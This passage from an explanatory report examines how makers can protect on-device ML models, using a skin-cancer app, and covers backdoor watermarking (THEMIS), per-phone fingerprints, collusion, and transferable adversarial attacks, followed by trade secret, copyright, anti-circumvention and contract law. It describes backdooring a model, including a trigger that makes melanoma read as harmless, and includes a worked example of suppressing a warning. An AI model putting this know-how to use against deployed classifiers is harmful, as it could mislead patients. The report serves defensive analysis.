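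| Data available for marking | Secret inputs that got the chosen label | Loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full dataset | 93–99% | Under 1 percentage point |
| A tenth of the dataset | 87–95% | 2–7 points |
| None | 80–90% | 4–13 points |

Huang and colleagues treat a model as a copy if it gives the chosen label to at least 40% of the secret inputs. They picked this threshold after comparing 100 marked models with 100 unmarked ones.

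Of 63,121 apps on Google Play, 403 had models in the right format, and THEMIS successfully marked 327 of them (81%). Some of the others had protection against repackaging, and some encrypted their models in ways that THEMIS couldn't handle. A marking counted as successful if the app still ran and responded to the secret pattern, even if its ordinary answers became less accurate.

One of the apps, which recognized skin cancer, encrypted its model and supplied no list of labels, so the team had to mark the model without real data. They succeeded in under five minutes. In their example, the secret pattern made the app label a melanoma as a harmless growth.

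This watermark is a backdoor, and the maker of a medical app should be wary of adding one that can hide a cancer. Secret inputs that no patient would submit, such as abstract pictures, would be safer. The maker, rather than an app store, should mark the model, because the maker has the training data and the model would lose much less accuracy. The maker should also tell any outside auditor about the mark, since an auditor looking for backdoors might find it.

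### Can a thief remove the mark?

THEMIS's marks carried over well to surrogate models trained by attackers. Huang and colleagues report that, across three ways of training a surrogate, 83–94% of the secret inputs still produced the chosen label, far above the 40% threshold. This is surprising because an attacker who submits ordinary photographs would never see the secret pattern. The paper doesn't explain how the surrogates learned it, so a model owner should repeat the test before relying on this result.

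THEMIS doesn't test whether the watermark survives fine-tuning or pruning (removing the less important weights), on the grounds that on-device models are read-only and can't be trained. But the THEMIS method itself makes these models editable, and a thief could do the same or convert the model to a format that supports training. Someone with usable weights is therefore the attacker most likely to remove the watermark, and the study provides little evidence about whether they could.

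Huang and colleagues suggest that only authorized app stores should have access to THEMIS, although they have published its code. They argue that a thief who obtained the tool could add a second mark but couldn't fully erase the first. The owner would then need other evidence, such as a dated record, to show which mark came first.

### Tracing a copy to one phone

If every copy of the skin-cancer model has the same watermark, a match shows who made the model but not who leaked it. To trace the leak, the maker could give each phone's copy a different mark, or fingerprint, and record which phone received which one.

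The mark has to be long enough that an unrelated model is unlikely to match by chance. Suppose the maker uses *n*-bit fingerprints for *N* phones, and each bit that it reads from an unrelated model is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The chance that the result matches one of the *N* fingerprints is

P = N / 2ⁿ.

There are only 1,048,576 possible 20-bit fingerprints, so if a million phones each have a different one, an unrelated model would match some innocent person's phone 95% of the time. With 64-bit fingerprints, the chance falls to about one in 18 trillion.

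A thief's fine-tuning may change a few bits, so the maker will probably want to accept near matches too. If it allows up to *e* wrong bits, the chance of a false match is at most

P ≤ N × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, e)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(n, k) again counts the ways to choose *k* from *n*. Allowing 8 wrong bits out of 64 raises the chance to as much as one in 3,600. The maker might consider this too high if it planned to check thousands of apps. With 128 bits and up to 16 wrong, the chance is at most about one in three trillion.

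These calculations treat the bits as independent coin flips. A rival's model that was honestly fine-tuned from the same public backbone would have weights similar to the maker's, so some of its bits might match more often than chance. The maker should measure this by trying to read fingerprints from other models built on that backbone.

Attackers can also work together. Suppose one phone's model has the fingerprint 1011 and another's has 1110. The phones' owners can compare the two models and find that they differ in the places that hold the second and fourth bits. They can then mix the two versions to produce 1111, which may belong to someone who had nothing to do with the theft. They could also average the weights of many copies, which would weaken all the marks.

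The maker can reduce this risk by choosing fingerprints that still identify at least one colluder after several copies are mixed. These fingerprints need many more bits as the number of colluders grows, and a model can hold only a limited number of bits before its answers get worse. Oesch and colleagues add that the fingerprints must survive fine-tuning, pruning and distillation without implicating innocent devices.

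Even a correct match identifies only a phone and doesn't show who copied the model. Malware might have copied it without the phone owner's knowledge, or the phone might have changed hands. The maker should therefore treat a match as a reason to investigate. How much weight it would carry in court is a separate question.

### Why one copied model endangers other phones

An attacker who has a model's weights can work out exactly how to fool it. Suppose a toy version of the skin-cancer model multiplies three measurements by 2, −3 and 1, adds the results, and warns the user if the total is above zero. A certain mole scores 0.5. The attacker lowers the first and third measurements by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1, which changes the score by

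−0.2 − 0.3 − 0.1 = −0.6.

The new score is −0.1, so the warning disappears. As with the altered pictures for SafetyCore, the trick works on every phone that has the same weights.

Another phone might have a model with the weights −1, −3 and 2, which also gives the original mole a score of 0.5. The same changes lower this score by only 0.4, so this phone still gives a warning. But if the attacker makes each change 30% larger, neither phone gives a warning. Giving phones different models can therefore make such attacks less reliable without preventing them.

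*Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested this idea with VeilNN, a system that produces a different version of a model for each user. VeilNN adds groups of neurons whose effects cancel out, and adds, splits and merges layers. These steps make the original harder to reconstruct, but they are designed to leave the model's answers unchanged, so they can't do much on their own to stop an altered picture from working on another phone. VeilNN also makes small random changes to the weights, which shift the dividing lines between the model's answers.

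The team captured one version at a time, used it to create misleading pictures, and tried them on the other versions. Across five attack methods, an average of 49.19% of the attacks failed, so slightly more than half still worked. The paper's conclusion calls this a 49.19% reduction in the attack success rate, but the figure is the share of attacks that failed. In a separate comparison, that share fell from 57% to 35% as the changes to the pictures became larger. Retraining the model separately for each phone did somewhat worse, and its share fell from 44% to 30%. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist misleading pictures, stopped none of the attacks when every phone had the same model.

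VeilNN protects phones much less well against an attacker who has the original model from which it makes each phone's version. With the original, 80% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 46% with only one phone's version. This gives the maker another reason to guard the original against insiders.

Zhang and colleagues warn that an attacker who captures several phones might also be able to reconstruct something close to the original model by comparing the copies statistically, which is why VeilNN changes the layers as well as the weights. Their main results don't show how the protection weakens as the number of captured phones grows. Oesch and colleagues want researchers to report this, and point out that models with different weights often share the same weaknesses.

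### What different models cost

The accuracy of the VeilNN versions differed from the original's by an average of 3.29% at the recommended settings. That might be acceptable in an app that sorts holiday photographs, but in the skin-cancer app, two people with the same mole could get different advice because they had different phones. The maker would have to test every version on enough patients to know it was safe, and repeat the tests after each update. Oesch and colleagues list training, validation and updates among the drawbacks of using different versions. They also note that this approach doesn't help if all the phones share a decryption key or a software flaw.

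A cheaper compromise would be to make, say, ten versions, test each one thoroughly and distribute them at random. Capturing one phone would directly expose about a tenth of the others. But an attacker who kept buying phones would need only about 29 on average to collect all ten versions, and pictures designed to fool all ten at once would probably work on nearly every phone.

Having several versions protects the app's other users more than the maker's investment, because a rival who steals any one version still gets a good skin-cancer model.

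The maker can also send out a new model once it learns of a theft. Pictures designed to fool the old model may then stop working, though many will probably still fool a replacement built on the same backbone. Phones that stay offline will keep the old model. The maker could shut the app down on those phones until they update, but Oesch and colleagues warn that disabling a healthy device, such as a heart monitor, can do as much harm as an attack.

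## Which legal rights cover a model on someone else's device?

If someone copies the skin-cancer model, its maker's legal rights depend heavily on how that person copied it. In the United States and the European Union, people who lawfully buy a product may generally take it apart to learn its secrets. Copyright probably doesn't protect the weights, so the maker must rely mainly on trade secret law and on the terms its customers accepted.

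### Trade secrets and reverse engineering

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. The U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) also requires that the owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret and that competitors can't easily discover it by proper means. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) sets similar conditions. Neither definition requires a human author, so a model's weights can qualify. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide whose US chapter comes from the law firm Sidley Austin, lists weights among the candidates for trade secret protection.

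Trade secret law restricts only certain ways of getting a secret. The US definition of "improper means" includes theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy, but expressly excludes reverse engineering. *Reverse Engineering*, a review of US case law, quotes Judge Richard Posner: "it is perfectly lawful to 'steal' a firm's trade secret by reverse engineering." In the EU, people may lawfully learn a secret through "observation, study, disassembly or testing" of a product they lawfully possess, unless they have a valid legal duty not to.

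The maker would therefore have a much stronger case against an employee who took the weights home than against a customer who found them on their own phone. The EU directive also forbids unauthorized copying of electronic files "lawfully under the control of the trade secret holder", but it isn't obvious who controls a model on a customer's phone. A readable file seems to be under the customer's control. If the model is in an enclave, the maker could argue that it still controls the file because the customer can't open it.

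### Does shipping readable weights give up the secret?

Leaving the weights readable weakens the maker's trade secret claim. Anyone who can unpack an app can find them, so a court might decide that competitors could easily have obtained them. The maker would also struggle to show that it took reasonable measures to keep them secret. Many app makers may have this problem, since 41% of the machine-learning apps that Sun and colleagues studied in 2021 left their models unprotected.

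What counts as reasonable depends on the circumstances. According to Chambers, companies typically combine technical controls such as encryption with staff training and confidentiality agreements. A readable model that the maker gave to ten hospitals under strict agreements might still be secret, while the same file in a free app with a million anonymous users probably wouldn't be. Even then, the maker would lose secrecy only for what the file reveals. The training photographs, training methods and any unreleased version could remain secret.

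Encryption makes the weights harder to obtain and is evidence of reasonable measures to keep them secret, even if someone eventually breaks it. An enclave should be stronger evidence. However, if the maker gave the model to hospitals, a defendant could point out that AMD and Intel exclude physical attacks from the protection they claim for their enclaves.

Neither encryption nor an enclave changes the rule on reverse engineering. A phone's owner who defeats the protection can argue that they only took apart a product that was hard to take apart. Doing so is usually unlawful only if it breaches a contract or violates a law against breaking encryption.

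### Copyright in the code, the file and the weights

The model's code, its file and its weights have different legal positions.

| Part | Copyright position |
|---|---|
| Code that prepares photographs and runs the model | Protected if a person wrote it |
| Architecture | The general design is an unprotected idea, though a written description or configuration file may be protected |
| Model file | Protected only as far as its contents are |
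| Weights | Probably unprotected in the US and doubtful in the EU, where a separate database right might apply |

Even the code may have weaker legal protection than it used to. The law firm KJK warns that work produced with a large language model may have no protection if no human contributed meaningfully as an author. The maker should therefore keep records of what its programmers wrote themselves.

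Someone who copies the whole app also copies its code, which gives the maker a straightforward copyright claim. But a careful thief can take only the weights and write new code to run them. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* notes that different code can run the same weights if the architecture matches.

The main argument against copyright in weights is that no person chooses them. US copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about a machine-generated picture. Ham reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026. Another argument is that weights are functional, because training sets each number to whatever reduces the model's errors. The EU's Court of Justice has held that expression dictated by technical function isn't original enough for copyright.

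The argument for copyright in model weights is that engineers choose the training data, the architecture and the goal, and that this control makes them the authors. Copyright also protects compiled programs, which, like weights, consist of numbers that nobody can easily read. But a compiled program is a translation of code that a person wrote, and weights have no such original. The US Copyright Office considers that even a detailed prompt doesn't give a user enough control over an AI system's output to make them its author. The same reasoning would count against engineers who choose training settings, though the Office was writing about outputs.

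Chambers reports that, as of mid-2026, no US decision had squarely established copyright in model weights. The Copyright Office has addressed a different question, whether weights can contain copies of other people's work. According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), the Office holds that anything contained in the weights is a fixed copy, but cites no case for this. That position would help a photographer whose pictures the skin-cancer model had memorized, but it wouldn't give the model's maker any rights.

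The EU also has a database right, which lasts 15 years and is available only to people and companies based in the EU. It protects databases whose contents took substantial investment to obtain, check or present. The Court of Justice counts only money spent on collecting existing material, not on creating new material. Wolters Kluwer argues that weights could still qualify because they represent information already in the training data, which training merely organizes. This argument seems weak, because nobody could find the skin-cancer model's weights by searching the clinics' photographs. The US has no equivalent right.

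A Chinese court has protected a copied app model under unfair competition law rather than copyright law (National Law Review, *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law*, 2025). Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had trained the model to turn people's photos and videos into animated characters, and a company called Yiruike later offered a similar effect in its B612 app. In March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court found that the two companies' models had nearly identical architectures and layer data, and that Yiruike had not shown any substantial differences. The ruling doesn't bind American or European courts, but it shows that a court can protect the investment in a model without deciding that anyone is its author.

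### When is breaking encryption unlawful?

Section 1201 of the U.S. Copyright Act prohibits circumventing a technical measure that controls access to "a work protected under this title". Circumvention includes decrypting a work without the copyright owner's permission, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*. A person can break this rule without making an infringing copy.

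Section 1201 applies only to copyrighted works. If an encrypted file contains only weights, and copyright doesn't cover weights, decrypting the file doesn't violate section 1201. The model's maker has a better argument if the file also contains code that the maker's programmers wrote.

American courts disagree about how broadly that argument applies. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a case about garage-door openers, one appeals court required a reasonable connection between the circumvention and the rights that copyright protects. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), another held that no connection to infringement was needed. Under the *Chamberlain* approach, a thief could argue that they broke the encryption only to reach numbers that copyright does not protect.

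Two EU directives cover the circumvention of technical protections. Directive 2001/29 forbids circumventing measures that protect copyrighted works or databases covered by the database right, so the debate over that right matters here too. For computer programs, Directive 2009/24 has a narrower rule against distributing circumvention tools or holding them for commercial purposes. Putting code in the encrypted package may therefore help the maker less in Europe than in the US.

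Section 1201 has several exceptions that matter to people who study models:

- **Security testing** needs the permission of the computer's owner, not the model's owner, so people can authorize tests on their own phones. The sole purpose must be to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw.
- **Encryption research** requires a lawfully obtained copy and a good-faith attempt to get permission first.
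- **Interoperability** allows a lawful user of a program to analyze the parts they need to make another program work with it.

The government also grants temporary exemptions every three years. Those granted in 2024 include one for security research, according to NTIA, the US agency consulted on them. In October 2026, the U.S. Copyright Office proposed renewing all the current exemptions until October 2030 except the one for medical device repair, which needs further review (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*).

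Researchers who study bias have less protection. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the head of the Office recommended against an exemption for research into bias and other harmful outputs, because online platforms' terms of service were the obstacle for these researchers, not section 1201. But section 1201 may be an obstacle for a researcher who wants to decrypt the skin-cancer model to find out why it does badly on dark skin. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that the section probably still prohibits breaking encryption for AI research that isn't about security. The researcher could argue that copyright doesn't cover the weights, but might have to defend a lawsuit to find out whether a court agrees.

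### What a contract adds

The maker can require its customers to agree not to extract or share the weights, or use the app's answers to train a competing model. If a customer breaks the agreement, the maker can sue without having to prove that the weights are secret or copyrighted. The maker should have users click to accept the terms, because website terms may be harder to enforce without that step, according to Chambers.

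A contract can also strengthen a trade secret claim. The EU directive allows reverse engineering "except when otherwise contractually agreed", though national law can limit such agreements. US law is less clear, because breaking a duty of secrecy is improper but reverse engineering isn't. A contract that only bans reverse engineering may therefore not be enough, and the maker should also have customers promise to keep confidential anything they discover.

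A contract doesn't bind someone who never agreed to it. Suppose a customer posts the weights on a forum and a rival downloads them. The maker can't sue the rival for breach of contract, but may have a trade secret claim if the rival knew, or should have known, that the customer had obtained or shared the weights unlawfully. If the customer broke no duty, the maker probably has no trade secret claim against the rival.

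If a rival has downloaded a model's weights, the model's maker should warn the rival promptly, because using the weights after the warning may be unlawful even if the download was innocent. If the weights have already spread widely, though, they may no longer be secret.

Proving what a rival knew can be difficult. In June 2026 a judge dismissed xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI over information from former xAI employees. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information.

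### Three ways of copying the skin-cancer model

The table shows how strong the maker's claims would probably be.

| | Phone owner reads the file | Hospital breaks an enclave | Competitor trains a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | Weak | Depends on the method and the contract | Weak, but disputed |
| Copyright in weights | Doubtful | Doubtful | None, because the competitor copies no weights |
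| Anti-circumvention | None if the file has no protection | Possible if the enclave protects copyrighted code | None for ordinary use |
| Contract | Good if the owner accepted the terms | Strong if the hospital signed a clear agreement | Good if the competitor accepted the terms |

A phone owner who reads an unprotected model file has probably done nothing unlawful unless they agreed not to read it. Even if they did agree, the model's maker might recover little money from someone who only studied the weights. The maker could claim more from someone who sold an app that used the weights.

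A hospital's legal position depends on how it breaks the enclave. If its administrators do so by measuring their own server's power use, they can call this reverse engineering, and the maker will need to rely on the contract. But if they use a stolen attestation key to trick the maker's server into sending them the decryption key, this looks like misrepresentation, which US trade secret law expressly lists as improper.

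The false attestation might also violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes a case in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who used others' credentials to get protected records from a public website. Requiring attestation before releasing a key may therefore strengthen the maker's legal claim as well as its security.

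A competitor who trains a surrogate copies neither code nor weights, and a label such as "benign" has no copyright. The skin-cancer app's answers contain nothing comparable to the protected material in the legal database Westlaw, whose owner sued a startup for using that material to build a competing product. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that an appeals court ruled against the startup.

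Lawyers disagree about whether training on a model's outputs can be trade secret theft. Sokhansanj thinks it very unlikely under current US law, because any customer can see ordinary outputs. In the closest precedent, *Compulife v. Newman*, a court allowed a claim over mass copying of insurance quotes from a website, but that case also involved a private database and allegedly copied software. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* presents the opposing theory, that the secret is everything the model has learned, which its owner has chosen to keep on its own servers. Under this theory, someone who accepted terms against imitation and then collected outputs on a large scale would not be an ordinary reverse engineer. The theory is weaker for an on-device model, because the maker has given customers the model itself.

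The competitor's clearest breach is therefore probably a breach of contract. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic took the same view when they accused Chinese companies of training on their models' outputs, as Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee. Sokhansanj adds that breaking terms of service doesn't usually violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, though using false accounts to get around a ban might. The Act would probably help little against someone running the skin-cancer app offline on their own phone.

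Two bills in Congress address a different problem and seem unlikely to help the app's maker against a local competitor. *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) reports that a House committee had unanimously advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act by July 2026. The bill's text (U.S. Congress) focuses on foreign adversaries and "closed-source" American models. A separate bill from October would have NIST develop guidance against such copying, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026).

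### Would a watermark count as evidence?

No American or European court appears to have decided how much a model watermark proves. Chambers notes that the US has no special rules of evidence for AI, so the maker would probably present a match through an expert witness. The rival's expert could ask how often unrelated models match by chance, especially if both companies started from the same public backbone.

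In the US, a watermark might be most useful at the start of a lawsuit, when the maker must give plausible reasons for its accusation. If the case goes ahead, the maker can ask for the rival's training records, logs and, where relevant, weights. Experts could then compare the two models directly, as the Beijing court did with Douyin's. That comparison would usually be more convincing than the watermark.

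European courts can order a rival to stop using a trade secret before the full case is heard. They can first require evidence that the secret exists, that it belongs to the model's maker, and that the rival obtained or used it unlawfully. A watermark helps show where the rival's copy came from, but not how the rival got it. If each customer's copy has a different fingerprint, the maker could link the rival's copy to a particular customer's contract, but the fingerprint wouldn't prove that the customer broke the contract.

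A watermark that carried over to a surrogate could support a claim that the competitor had trained on the app's answers. The maker would still need to show that the competitor, or someone working for it, had accepted terms forbidding such training.

Before releasing the model, the maker should give an independent party a dated hash of the watermark's secret inputs. This would help show that the maker hadn't invented the test after seeing the rival's model. Courts can restrict who sees confidential evidence, but the maker should still keep some inputs in reserve, since a rival who learned all of them could train its model to stop responding to them.
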